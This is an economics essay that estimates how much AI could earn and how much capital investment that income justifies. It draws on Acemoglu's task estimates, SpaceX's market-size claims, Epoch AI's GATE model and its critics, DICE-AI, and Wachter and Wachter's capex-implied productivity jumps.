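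AI that replaces workers can earn its owner far more than it adds to output. If it does for $86 what a person did for $100, the economy saves $14 but the owner receives $86. If AI completely took over tasks that account for 4.6% of the world's pay, or about $2.9 trillion a year, and did them at a 14% discount, it would earn about $2.5 trillion a year. Critics and defenders of the AI boom both tend to overlook that AI could have a small effect on productivity and still be a fairly large industry.

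Acemoglu's calculation is a weak guide to the upper end of AI's potential income for two reasons. Its inputs describe AI tools from 2024 or earlier, and a more capable technology would affect more tasks and save more on each. The rule also holds only when AI cuts the cost of existing tasks, so income from new products or faster scientific research would be additional. But Wachter and Wachter point out that task-based studies with newer data also imply much smaller productivity gains than companies' current investment implies.

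### What the high estimates imply

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million additional workers, each producing as much as today's average cognitive worker. At $175,000 each, they would add $52 trillion a year to output. This is close to the $50 trillion that people now earn, but it is extra output, not a transfer of their wages. The estimate assumes that the last of the 300 million is as valuable as the first, whereas in the production formula above, adding workers without adding other capital lowers the value of each.

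In May 2026, as SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public, its prospectus put the market for AI at $26.5 trillion, a figure that has been widely quoted. Elon Musk's rocket company had merged with xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, in February. Stratechery's *The SpaceX IPO and Data Centers in Space* quotes the breakdown: $22.7 trillion in "enterprise applications", $2.4 trillion in AI infrastructure, $760 billion in consumer subscriptions and $600 billion in digital advertising. The total is about a fifth of gross world product, even though it excludes China and Russia.

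SpaceX's $28.5 trillion figure is a "total addressable market", which, as Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026) explains, means the most a company could sell if it won every potential customer. It is not a forecast of what SpaceX or the AI industry will earn. SpaceX gives no year for it and warns investors that such estimates "may prove to be inaccurate". The figures look like yearly sums, although Fortune (2026) assumes they are totals over at least a couple of decades. The blog capefearadvisors, in *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, reproduced several of them as yearly sums. For example, 1.75 billion households paying $42 a month for home broadband come to $882 billion a year, close to the $870 billion in the prospectus.

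The $22.7 trillion for enterprise applications is harder to reproduce. Capefearadvisors traces it to an estimate of the entire digital economy by the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, and APNIC's *The economics of SpaceX* (2026) also describes it as the expected size of the digital economy. If that is right, the figure includes phone service, card payments, film streaming and online shopping, so an online shop's shoe sales would count as part of the market for AI. Damodaran, in *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation*, guesses that the AI total covers most of the operating expenses of all businesses. On either reading, SpaceX has measured activity in which AI might play a part, and customers would pay AI companies only a fraction of that amount.

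The infrastructure figure has a different weakness, because it seems to assume that chip rental prices won't fall. According to capefearadvisors, you can get a similar figure by taking a projection of data-centre power in 2030, converting the AI part into about 126 million chips, and renting them all out at $3.33 an hour, the typical price for an Nvidia H100 chip in 2025. That price had been about $8 in early 2023. If it fell to $1.75 by 2030, SpaceX's $2.4 trillion would shrink by roughly half. A much larger supply of chips would probably lower the price, so it is a mistake to multiply that supply by today's price. The same mistake is easy to make with wages.

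Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, says the AI estimate "borders on fantasy" and puts the market for AI products and services at $3–4 trillion. In an interview reported by Krasnova in *SpaceX IPO stymied by AI*, he tied the market's size to how many workers AI replaces. He expects $4–5 trillion if AI partially replaces workers and $12–15 trillion if it replaces about half of them. He thinks $26 trillion would require AI to replace nearly everyone. Half of the world's pay is about $31 trillion, so if his figures cover the whole world, AI that replaced half of workers would earn 40 to 50 cents for each dollar of wages it displaced.

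Damodaran also expects AI suppliers to keep less of their revenue as profit than he once thought. After reading the prospectus, he cut the long-run operating margin he assumes for SpaceX's AI business from 45% to 25%, because of competition and the high cost of delivering AI services. Heavy users raise a supplier's computing and electricity costs, and a supplier that passes those costs on will lose customers.

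Claims about market size have often been wrong, some too high and others too low. Uber's 2019 prospectus put its market at $5.7 trillion, which covered nearly every journey in 175 countries. Amazon's 1997 prospectus mentioned only the $90 billion book trade, according to Axios.

### From income to capital

Whatever AI earns, only part of it pays for equipment. Wachter and Wachter assume that 1% more capital raises the AI sector's output by α%, where α is the share of income paid to capital. The last dollar of capital then adds α × income ÷ stock to yearly output. Companies should keep buying equipment until this equals the user cost, so the stock of capital that a given income can support is:

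stock = (income × share paid to capital) ÷ (required return + depreciation)

Masayoshi Son forecasts that AI income will equal a fifth of gross world product in 2040, which would be $25 trillion a year at the 2026 level of output. That share is within the range of 8 to 39% that Wachter and Wachter infer from companies' own spending for the economy they model. They assume that capital receives one third of AI income, or $8.3 trillion a year in this case. They also assume a required return of 15% and depreciation of 25%, which corresponds to a four-year life for servers. Capital must therefore earn 40% of its value each year, so $8.3 trillion would support a stock of about $21 trillion. Companies would have to spend $5.2 trillion a year just to replace the quarter of that stock that wears out, which is close to Son's estimate of almost $5 trillion.

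One third is a conventional capital share for a whole economy, where most income goes to workers. The AI sector probably pays more of its income to capital, because a data centre needs few staff once running. At a 60% share, the same $25 trillion supports $37.5 trillion of capital and $9.4 trillion a year of replacement. This share should exclude profits from market power. If a company can charge far more than its costs, the excess makes its stock more valuable but doesn't make another server worth buying.

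The table applies both shares to the estimates above, in trillions of dollars. Damodaran's figures are the midpoints of his ranges.

| Case | AI income per year | Capital stock, one-third share | Yearly replacement, one-third share | Capital stock, 60% share | Yearly replacement, 60% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate, AI assists workers | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Acemoglu's tasks, AI replaces workers | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
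| Damodaran's market for AI products and services | 3.5 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Damodaran, half of workers replaced | 13.5 | 11.3 | 2.8 | 20.3 | 5.1 |
| A fifth of gross world product | 25 | 20.8 | 5.2 | 37.5 | 9.4 |
| Wachter and Wachter's reading of Amodei | 52 | 43.3 | 10.8 | 78.0 | 19.5 |

Income in the formula means contribution to GDP, but Damodaran estimates revenue, so his two rows are somewhat too high. The first two rows are probably too high as well, because they apply Acemoglu's percentages for the US to the whole world, and office work makes up less of the economy in poorer countries.

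AI investment in 2026 is roughly $0.6–1.0 trillion. If AI only assists workers on the tasks Acemoglu identified, current spending is already at least twice what the income could support. If AI replaces people on those same tasks, current spending is about right. If it replaces half of all workers, investment could eventually be several times higher. Spending $0.8 trillion a year indefinitely would build up a capital stock of $3.2 trillion, at which point new purchases would only replace what wears out. To support that stock, AI would have to earn $3.8 trillion a year (3% of gross world product) if a third of its income goes to capital, or $2.1 trillion (1.7%) if 60% does.

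The required return and the depreciation rate matter less than the income, but both are very uncertain. Wachter and Wachter cite a range of 10 to 25% for the return. With $25 trillion of income and a one-third share, a 10% return raises the stock to $23.8 trillion, and a 25% return lowers it to $16.7 trillion. If equipment lost 40% of its value each year instead of 25%, the stock worth owning would fall from $20.8 trillion to $15.2 trillion, but yearly replacement spending would rise from $5.2 trillion to $6.1 trillion. Spending on short-lived chips can therefore be high even when the capital stock is fairly modest.

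The replacement figures also assume that AI income has stopped growing. If it were still growing by 10% a year, the capital stock would have to grow at the same rate, and yearly investment in the $25 trillion case would be $7.3 trillion at a one-third share.

All of these capital stocks are worth owning only in the year the income arrives. A server that loses a quarter of its remaining value each year is worth less than 6% of its original price after ten years. Someone certain that AI will earn $25 trillion in 2036 should want $21 trillion of equipment in place by then, but has little reason to buy it in 2026. The exception is spending that makes the income arrive sooner, such as spending on research and the computing it needs. Potlogea and Ho's case for investing far more today depends on this exception.

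## How much investment would be best if AI could automate most work?

Epoch AI's *GATE*, published in March 2025, is the most detailed attempt to work out how much the world should spend to make transformative AI arrive sooner. Potlogea and Ho report that with GATE's default settings, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was about $25 trillion, more than fifty times what the nine cloud companies TrendForce tracks spent that year.

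### What one year is worth

Suppose that AI able to do all work would add $50 trillion a year to world output, and that on the present course it will arrive in 2036. If extra spending brought it forward to 2035, the world would gain one more year of that output. At a discount rate of 10%, $50 trillion nine years from now is worth $21 trillion today. It is worth $32 trillion at 5% and $14 trillion at 15%.

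The five largest American spenders will invest about $0.8 trillion in 2026. At the 10% rate, this would be worth it to the world if it brought full automation forward by two weeks. If there is only a 10% chance that AI will ever do all work, it would have to do so by about four and a half months. The value is higher if AI's contribution keeps growing after it arrives, because the world then stays a year ahead for good. If the yearly gain grew by 5% a year, the $21 trillion value of getting full automation a year sooner would double.

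The $50 trillion matches Potlogea and Ho's round figure for world wages, but here it has to be extra output, not wages that would otherwise go to workers. That is not an extravagant guess for AI that can do everything. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a 62% rise in output with one AI worker for every human worker, which would be about $78 trillion a year at the 2026 level of output.

The calculation doesn't account for how much sooner automation would arrive with more spending. At a 10% discount rate, $20 trillion is a fair price for getting automation a year earlier, but far too much if it arrives only six months earlier. To estimate the speedup, we need a model of how spending leads to automation.

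### From dollars to automated tasks

In *GATE*, investment first buys effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. At the start of the simulation, a dollar of hardware performs 10¹⁸ operations a year. Research can make both hardware and software more efficient, according to the same rule:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

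The constant θ sets the pace of progress, which is initially 27.5% a year for hardware and 70% for software. The default λ is 0.14, so doubling research spending speeds up progress by only 10%. Each doubling of efficiency slows further progress by about 5% for hardware (φ = 0.08) and 20% for software (φ = 0.32). Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware helps only new purchases.

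The planner can't simply order as many chips as it likes. Expanding quickly runs into bottlenecks such as chip factories, which take about two years to build. If *x* is the capacity added in a year as a fraction of existing capacity, the default settings make the average price:

price = normal price × [(1 + 2x)⁴ − 1] ÷ 8x

Chips lose 30% of their capacity a year, and just replacing that loss costs 2.3 times the normal price. Adding as much capacity in a year as already exists costs ten times the normal price, and adding twice as much costs 39 times. Spending fifty times as much would therefore buy far less than fifty times as many chips, and much of the $25 trillion would go toward the higher prices of expanding quickly.

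The planner next divides its compute between training AI models and running them. A model needs to be trained only once, since anyone can copy the finished model, but every copy needs compute to run. Running a model for longer on each problem can partly make up for less training. By default, using a hundred times more compute per problem has the same effect as using ten times more in training. The gain from running a model for longer is capped at the equivalent of about 300 times more training.

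In the model, more training lets AI do more tasks. At the start, AI and older computers can do 10% of the world's tasks, and the largest training run uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Full automation takes about 3 × 10³⁶ operations, a figure from Cotra's 2020 forecast. The share of tasks automated starts to rise at roughly 4 × 10³⁰ operations, and each tenfold increase in training after that automates about another 15% of tasks.

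Compute for running AI then determines how many "digital workers" perform each task. The easiest tasks need 10¹⁵ operations a year per worker, and the hardest need 10²⁴. At the starting price of hardware, a digital worker for the hardest tasks needs about $1 million of chips, far more than Erdil and Besiroglu's rough estimate of $15,000 for hardware that matches a human brain. This cost falls as hardware and software improve.

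People and digital workers together produce the world's output, Y:

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

W = (average of Wᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.65

As in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, A is technology, which stays constant here, and K is ordinary capital. Wᵢ is the amount of work done on task *i*, and W combines all the tasks. With the substitution parameter ρ at −0.65, the tasks that still need people limit total output. This value is a rough midpoint of estimates of how easily American businesses substitute capital for labour. Those estimates don't measure how easily one task can replace another.

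The table below applies these formulas to an economy in which AI labour becomes unlimited in the tasks AI can do and people do the rest. Each figure is output as a multiple of what it would be if people did every task, with ordinary capital held fixed. A ρ of −5 is the most pessimistic setting users can choose.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Default ρ, workers can change tasks | Default ρ, workers cannot change tasks | ρ = −5, workers can change tasks |
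|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 45 | 10 | 6 |

These are ceilings, but they explain why growth in the model is so fast. An economy that went from automating no tasks to automating 30% of them in three years, and reached the ceiling, would grow by about 22% a year. Potlogea and Ho were surprised to find growth above 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated, and concluded that people overestimate how much the remaining tasks slow growth.

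### The planner's choice

Every year, the planner divides output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. It chooses the whole path at once to maximize the welfare of a typical household:

welfare = ∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × [c^(1 − η) − 1] ÷ (1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person in year t, β is a discount rate of 5% and n is population growth of 0.25%. The parameter η, 1.45 by default, makes an extra dollar worth less to richer people. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar adds 37% as much to welfare as it did before.

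This gives the planner a reason not to sacrifice too much for people who will be much richer. The return it requires on investment is β plus η times the growth rate of consumption per person, or about 9% if consumption grows by 3% a year and 34% if it grows by 20%. The planner still invests enormous sums because, in the model, the rewards are even larger and come within a few years.

The $25 trillion is about 24% of gross world product. The announcement of *GATE* gave a figure of 20%, or nearly $20 trillion a year, and called it unrealistic. Little of the money would earn a return at first, because the planner is paying to reach automation sooner.

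In the model, the world's gross saving is about 27% of output, and this much AI investment would take almost all of it. The world also has about $450 trillion of ordinary capital, which loses 6.5% of its value a year, so maintaining it costs another $29 trillion annually. To pay for both, people would have to consume far less, or let houses, roads and factories wear out without replacing them. The model's planner does move money from ordinary capital to chips and data centres.

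### Two tests of the $25 trillion

To make the model more cautious, Potlogea and Ho first had the planner undervalue research spending by a factor of ten. This allowed for research benefits that developers can't capture, such as those from ideas that rivals copy. The best level of investment in 2025 barely changed.

This result is limited because the planner undervalues research but not chips, so it still counts the full benefit of running AI. Research also responds weakly to money in this model. If λ is 0.14, a planner that thinks its research is a tenth as effective as it really is expects progress to be only 28% slower. The test doesn't cover a company that expects to keep only a tenth of the value of everything its data centres produce, which would have a much stronger reason to cut back.

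Potlogea and Ho then made the planner uncertain about how much AI could automate, with a 50% chance that it would never do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it would eventually do them all. The two possibilities looked identical until AI reached 30% of tasks, so the planner had to make its early investments without knowing which was true. With both changes, the best investment in 2025 fell from 24% of output to about 15%, or roughly $16 trillion.

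That is still more than thirty times what the nine companies spent. But even the bad outcome in this test is fairly good, because AI that does 30% of tasks could raise output by up to 80%, according to the table above. Acemoglu expects AI to affect less than 5% of tasks within a decade. The test shows that a large AI investment would still be best even with a risk that AI partly disappoints, but it doesn't include the possibility that AI stays a modest technology.

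A third change, which kept workers from moving to new tasks when AI took over their old ones, worsened the remaining bottlenecks. With all three changes, the world economy still grew by 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak.

### What the reviewers objected to

The default run also predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call "extremely unlikely". In the podcast review *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) put the chance of growth above 20% at about one in a thousand, and studying the model did not change their minds. Growth that fast would need large gains almost everywhere, including among people who mine ore by hand or clean houses. Benzell assumed that AI could take over at most a quarter of the world's work without new physical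 equipment, and thought that two years was too short to build that equipment.

Normal growth in 2027 wouldn't refute the model, because its forecast assumes that the world spent $25 trillion in 2025, which it did not. But the reviewers also could not get the model to forecast normal growth. Even with the latest date for full automation that Epoch AI's website allowed, Benzell got growth of 10% by 2030. When Fradkin changed how much extra training separates the first newly automated tasks from the last, a number he said nobody knows, the growth surge moved by a year.

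The economist Ben Golub was more favourable in a review published by Epoch AI. Golub praised the paper's treatment of hardware and software and recommended publication, but objected to holding ρ constant. The relationship between people and AI will probably change as AI improves. For instance, a system that does routine work for an experienced lawyer makes the lawyer more valuable now, but a later system might replace the lawyer. Golub suspected that the model's main conclusions could be fragile if ρ changed over time or differed between industries.

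The most obvious omission from *GATE* is robots. In the model, software alone can eventually do any job, which is one cause of the unrealistic investment figure, according to its announcement. Benzell and Fradkin point out that full automation would mean replacing much of the world's equipment, which could take as long as switching all cars to electric.

This weakens the case for $25 trillion more than it weakens the general argument. If AI could do only Benzell's quarter of the world's work, unlimited AI labour could still raise output by 61% at the default ρ, or by 25% at the most pessimistic value. A 25% gain is about $32 trillion a year at the 2026 level of output. At a 10% discount rate, getting that gain in 2035 instead of 2036 would be worth about $13 trillion today. These estimates assume that people who lose desk jobs can move into physical work, which would take time.

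Slow adoption would reduce the value of getting AI sooner. Suppose that businesses take twenty years to make full use of AI after it becomes able to do all work, and that the gain rises evenly over that time. Getting AI a year earlier then brings the whole process forward by a year, which is worth about $10 trillion at a 10% discount rate, roughly half of the original $21 trillion. But if businesses are waiting for something that AI spending can't speed up, such as a change in the law, they gain nothing from earlier AI. *GATE* gives lawyers and judges as examples of jobs that regulation might protect. The value of earlier AI therefore depends crucially on whether AI's abilities are what limits automation.

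The model also has no companies, only a planner who makes every decision, receives every benefit and never has to raise money or find customers. Potlogea and Ho accept that real companies with market power might supply less AI labour than the planner would. But companies racing for a monopoly may invest too much, as Golub notes, or duplicate one another's training runs. Benzell suggested dividing the training compute by five, for five leading developers, but thought this might delay automation by only a year because compute is growing so fast.

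Some of the omissions may make the model too pessimistic rather than too optimistic. It leaves out technological progress outside AI, so batteries, for example, never improve, even in an economy with many digital researchers. Potlogea and Ho report that some AI researchers find the model far too conservative because AI might improve its own software very quickly without needing many more chips.

### Are investors wrong, or is the model?

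Potlogea and Ho list several possible reasons why the best level of investment in the model is fifty times the actual level. Investors may expect governments to restrict AI or tax its profits heavily. They may dislike bets whose odds they can't estimate, assume that the future will resemble the past, or copy one another. The model may also be wrong in ways that investors can see.

Potlogea and Ho don't claim to know which explanation matters most. They think the result should still move people at least somewhat towards the view that the world invests too little in AI, after weighing it against the harm AI might do. Epoch AI warns users of the model that its results depend on its assumptions and are not Epoch AI's own forecasts, and that its numbers are much less reliable than its description of how automation might unfold.

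The $25 trillion investment figure deserves even less weight than this cautious reading suggests, because it comes from the same model run as the 23% growth forecast. The planner spends so much in 2025 because the spending pays off so soon. Anyone who rejects the growth forecast, as the model's developers do, must also reject the investment figure. The gap between the $25 trillion and actual investment also doesn't show that investors are irrational, since no investor could collect the returns that the planner collects.

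The simpler argument about timing is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require growth in 2027 or a particular value of ρ. If AI is likely to do a large part of the world's work eventually, and if more spending brings that forward by even a few months, then spending several times today's amount could benefit the world. The second condition has less support, because nobody has measured how many months sooner this would happen with another trillion dollars of spending.

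### A model with a lower optimum

In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) also used a planner to find the best level of AI investment, but got a very different path. Their model, DICE-AI, adds an AI sector to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and the climate. The planner's goal depends on consumption, which AI raises and global warming reduces.

AI has no finish line in this model. It adds to growth a little at a time, in two ways. One is by helping people find new ideas:

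extra productivity growth = θ × (AI output above its baseline) × A^(−β)

A is the level of productivity, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. This β is unrelated to the discount rate in *GATE*. In the more modest of two scenarios, β is 3.1, so once productivity is 10% higher, the same amount of AI adds 26% less to growth. The other way is automation, which gradually raises the share of income that goes to capital.

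If AI only helped find ideas, the planner would invest heavily at first and then less as ideas became harder to find. If AI only automated tasks, the planner would invest more later, because the benefits of automation build up slowly. With both effects, the best share of output to invest in AI falls for some decades and then rises.

In the modest scenario, AI resembles earlier information technology. It raises output per person by about 4% by mid-century and 14% by 2100, before accounting for climate damage. The other scenario resembles an industrial revolution, with output per person growing by 4.1% a year in 2100 instead of 1.8%. Ye and colleagues chose the model's settings to produce these outcomes, so the model can't be used to judge which is more likely.

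| Case | Year | Best AI investment as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Potlogea and Ho, default settings | 2025 | 24% |
| Potlogea and Ho, undervalued research and uncertainty | 2025 | 15% |
| Ye and colleagues, like earlier information technology, weak climate policy | 2050 | 2.0% |
| Ye and colleagues, like earlier information technology, weak climate policy | 2100 | 3.3% |
| Ye and colleagues, like an industrial revolution, weak climate policy | 2100 | 5.1% |
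| Ye and colleagues, like an industrial revolution, warming limited to 2°C | 2100 | 12.7% |
| Actual investment | 2026 | 0.5–0.8% |

Climate policy makes such a large difference in the industrial-revolution scenario because unchecked warming would destroy much of what AI could produce. Limiting warming makes AI capital more valuable in the long run, so the planner buys more of it.

The study doesn't report AI investment in dollars for 2025, but its results allow a rough estimate. Dividing the planner's reported spending on cutting emissions by the reported ratio of that spending to AI investment gives about $4 trillion in the modest scenario and $20 trillion in the industrial-revolution scenario, in 2019 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. Because the published figures are rounded, the first estimate could be from about $2 trillion to $9 trillion, and the second from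 $14 trillion to $30 trillion.

So the two models may not give very different results for a transformative technology. The $20 trillion is close to Epoch AI's figure, even though AI never automates all work in DICE-AI. In the modest scenario, Ye and colleagues assumed that AI's effect on productivity by 2030 would be only half of Acemoglu's central estimate for a decade. More surprisingly, optimal investment in that scenario was still several times what companies invested in 2025.

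Much of the explanation is that the planner requires a lower return on capital than companies do. Its discount rate starts at 1.1% and rises by 1.35 percentage points for each point of growth, so it is about 3.9% in the modest scenario. AI capital loses 10% of its value a year. Together these give a user cost of about 14 cents a year per dollar of capital, compared with the 40 cents that Wachter and Wachter assume for companies. DICE-AI also has no extra cost for expanding quickly, and its planner counts benefits to everyone for the rest of the century. A dollar that arrives in 25 years is worth 38 cents to this planner, but only 3 cents to a company that requires a return of 15%.

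## What do companies' own spending decisions imply?

Wachter and Wachter work backwards from what companies spend on AI, rather than asking what a planner should spend. They assume the companies aren't destroying value and solve for the jump in AI productivity that would make the 2024–2027 spending break even, which is about 2.7 times.

The jump applies only to the AI sector, which is about 3% of the US economy in the model. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter said some readers on X had misunderstood this.

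### From spending to a jump in productivity

The model uses a standard formula for the AI sector's output:

AI output = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

K is capital, and z is productivity, which combines the number of workers in the sector with how much each can do. A 2.7-fold rise in z is equivalent to having 2.7 times as many equally capable workers, and the sector should give them 2.7 times as much equipment. We can therefore infer productivity growth from the growth in equipment.

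Wachter and Wachter first estimate how much equipment the companies had before the boom. The five largest spenders invested $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced what wore out, and a quarter wears out each year, they owned $620 billion of equipment ($155 billion ÷ 0.25).

Suppose productivity then jumps by a factor *m*, and the companies want *m* times as much equipment. In the first year, three quarters of the old stock is still there, so they buy 620 × (*m* − 0.75). In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the new stock, which adds 620 × 0.75*m* in total. Over the four years:

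spending = 620 × (1.75*m* − 0.75)

Actual and expected spending for 2024–2027 comes to $2,452 billion, so:

*m* = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 = 2.69

Newer figures hardly change this. With $795 billion for 2026 and Goldman Sachs's forecast of $1.2 trillion for 2027, the jump is 2.8 times.

The required return doesn't appear in the calculation, although it affects how much equipment is worth owning:

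best capital stock = z × [(1/3) ÷ (required return + depreciation)]^1.5

A higher required return shrinks the optimal capital stock by the same proportion before and after the jump, so the ratio of the two stocks is the same whether investors require 10% or 25%. This is useful because nobody knows the right figure.

But the required return cancels only if it stays the same. If enthusiasm for AI had cut it from 15% to 10%, companies would want 22% more equipment even without a jump, and a jump of 2.2 times would explain their spending. If investors had become more worried and required 20%, the jump would have to be 3.2 times. Wachter and Wachter think the required return has, if anything, risen.

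The depreciation rate matters too, because it determines the estimate of the original stock. Wachter and Wachter also try 15%, which allows for long-lived buildings. The original stock is then $1,033 billion and the jump is 2.2 times.

### Three futures after 2027

Once companies have caught up with the jump, they only need to replace equipment as it wears out. For their $1,669 billion of equipment, that would cost about $417 billion a year, less than 40% of estimated spending for 2027. So even if managers have been right about everything so far, they should cut spending by more than half unless something else improves.

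Wachter and Wachter therefore allow for more jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in 2029 and a 50% chance of another in 2030.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | AI capital | AI output share | Added GDP | Later yearly investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("moderate") | 25% | $1,763 billion | 8% | 5% | $441 billion |
| One ("transformative") | 50% | $4,745 billion | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
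| Two ("singularity") | 25% | $12,769 billion | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

The added GDP is small in the first row because the AI sector starts small. Its yearly output rises from about $740 billion to $2.0 trillion, in an economy of about $24 trillion. The model leaves out any benefit that cheaper AI brings to other industries, and Jessica Wachter agreed in the interview that its GDP figures are too low in that respect.

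The 50% yearly chance is an assumption. She explained that "nobody knows" and that a coin flip best represents this. But being unsure about AI doesn't justify assuming a 50% chance of a 2.7-fold jump every year. Someone equally unsure might give even odds to one such jump in a decade. Wachter and Wachter point to the forecasting site Metaculus, where in March 2026 the median forecast for artificial general intelligence was about 2028. But that forecast is about what AI will be able to do, and the AI sector's productivity might not jump in the same year.

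Whether today's investment looks small depends largely on the assumed yearly chance of a jump. Later investment averages about $1.5 trillion a year across the three scenarios, nearly twice what the five companies will spend in 2026. If the yearly chance of a jump were 20%, the average would be about $790 billion, almost exactly the 2026 figure. At 10% it would be about $600 billion, so companies would, on average, cut spending from its 2026 level.

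Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, considers the scenario with no further jumps the most useful for decisions and treats the other two as tail cases. Wachter and Wachter's probabilities imply a 75% chance of at least one further jump, so treating those cases as tails amounts to rejecting the coin flip. That seems reasonable, because the scenario with no further jumps depends on money that companies have spent or plan to spend, while the other two also need breakthroughs that the spending data can't reveal.

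For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter infer the chance of a jump from share prices. In May 2026 the companies in the S&P 500 index paid yearly dividends worth 1.06% of their share prices. Long-term US government bonds protected against inflation yielded 2.7%, and Wachter and Wachter add 5 percentage points for the risk of owning shares, which gives a required return of roughly 8%. A standard formula links the three quantities:

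dividend yield = required return − dividend growth

Dividends must therefore grow by about 7% a year. A jump adds 169% to AI productivity, so if jumps provide all the growth, their yearly probability is 7% ÷ 169%, or about 4%.

The 4% figure is rough because it applies the growth that investors expect from the whole stock market to the AI sector and attributes all of it to possible jumps. If 2.5 percentage points of that growth came from ordinary economic growth, the probability would be 2.7%. A 4% chance of a jump has little effect on investment, raising the amount of equipment worth owning by only about 6%, but it matters a lot for growth over decades. In simulations that start from the scenario with no further jumps by 2030, AI adds an average of 30% to GDP by 2050, with an 80% chance that the gain is between 5% and 58%.

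### Has the jump already happened?

The calculation shows what managers must believe if their spending is sensible, but those beliefs may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the current spending could be a bubble like the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, when companies built far more capacity than customers then wanted. They note in their slides that if managers are too optimistic, 2.7 is an upper bound on the true productivity gain. In the interview, Jessica Wachter described the rationality of the investments as a starting assumption, which she defended by saying that the largest American companies have mostly allocated capital well over the past twenty years.

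She also said it is not unusual for a listed company to triple its productivity, but that it would be unusual for so many large companies to do so at once. This was her impression, and she had not yet collected all the data.

Wachter and Wachter place the jump before 2024, so we can look for it in economic statistics. Federal Reserve staff find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that AI's effect on overall productivity growth appears small so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Furman believes a small gain is beginning to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

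Wachter and Wachter accept that the boom does not yet show up in the productivity data. In their slides, they argue that this fits their model, because output doesn't rise fully until companies have installed the extra equipment. But the delay explains only part of the gap. In their formula, a 2.7-fold jump raises the AI sector's output by 93% immediately, even with no new equipment, because 2.69^(2/3) is 1.93. That alone would have added almost 3% to GDP, which should be visible by now.

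Managers may instead be building for a jump that they expect. In the model, a chance *p* of a jump next year multiplies the best capital stock by:

[(1 − *p*) + *p* × *m*^(2/3)]^1.5

A 50% chance of a 4.9-fold jump in productivity, or a 10% chance of a 33-fold jump, would justify the same 2.7-fold increase in equipment even if productivity hadn't risen yet. Wachter and Wachter recognize that spending in anticipation of later jumps would lower their estimate of the first one. Spending data can't show whether companies already have a moderate gain or only hope for a larger one, but the weak productivity figures make the second explanation more plausible.

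Wachter and Wachter conclude that if the boom doesn't come, the build-out will be the largest misallocation of capital in history. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) similarly warns that productivity must nearly triple or the money may be wasted. But productivity could also rise by a smaller amount. If it only doubles, companies will want $1,240 billion of equipment and own $1,669 billion. At 25% depreciation, the excess would wear out in about a year if they stopped buying. If productivity doesn't jump, that would take more than three years, and the losses would be far larger.

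### When every company expects to win

Companies in a race may each invest as if they will win most of the market, though only one of them can. Wachter and Wachter test this by repeating the calculation separately for each company, assuming that company expects to be the only survivor in 2027.

| Company | Investment in 2022 | Investment in 2024–2027 | Implied jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $64 billion | $700 billion | 2.0 times |
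| Meta | $31 billion | $441 billion | 2.5 times |
| Alphabet | $31 billion | $579 billion | 3.1 times |
| Microsoft | $24 billion | $534 billion | 3.6 times |
| Oracle | $5 billion | $198 billion | 6.1 times |

They conclude that the implied jump is large even for individual companies, but this doesn't answer the objection. In an industry with five equal companies and no growth, a company that took all its rivals' customers would increase its sales fivefold without any improvement in technology. A manager who expected to do this could sensibly buy five times as much equipment, but if all five managers did so, the industry would have five times what it needed. The jumps in the table may therefore partly reflect the market share that each company hopes to gain.

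Oracle's figure shows the problem most clearly. It is high largely because Oracle invested only $5 billion in 2022, so a few big contracts could multiply its spending. A contract is worth the same to Oracle whether better AI created the demand for it or a rival would otherwise have won it.

A company might also spend heavily just to keep its customers. *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026), from the investment firm Research Affiliates, argues that very high capex can preserve a company's competitive position without creating value for its investors. It estimates that more than half of the large American cloud companies' 2026 capex will replace obsolete hardware. Buying new chips can be the best choice for a company that would otherwise lose its customers, even if its profits end up no higher than before the AI race.

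### Why the figure could be too low

Other simplifications push the estimate down. The most important is that companies in the model catch up with the jump in the first year, whereas their actual spending accelerated every year.

| Year | Spending in the model | Actual or forecast spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1,202 billion | $226 billion |
| 2025 | $417 billion | $381 billion |
| 2026 | $417 billion | $755 billion |
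| 2027 | $417 billion | $1,090 billion |

The totals are equal, but equipment bought in 2027 has had less time to wear out. If we add up the actual spending and subtract 25% depreciation each year, the companies will own about $2,160 billion of equipment at the end of 2027, or 3.5 times the original stock. Wachter and Wachter's slides give a range of 3.4 to 5.0 times when companies catch up late.

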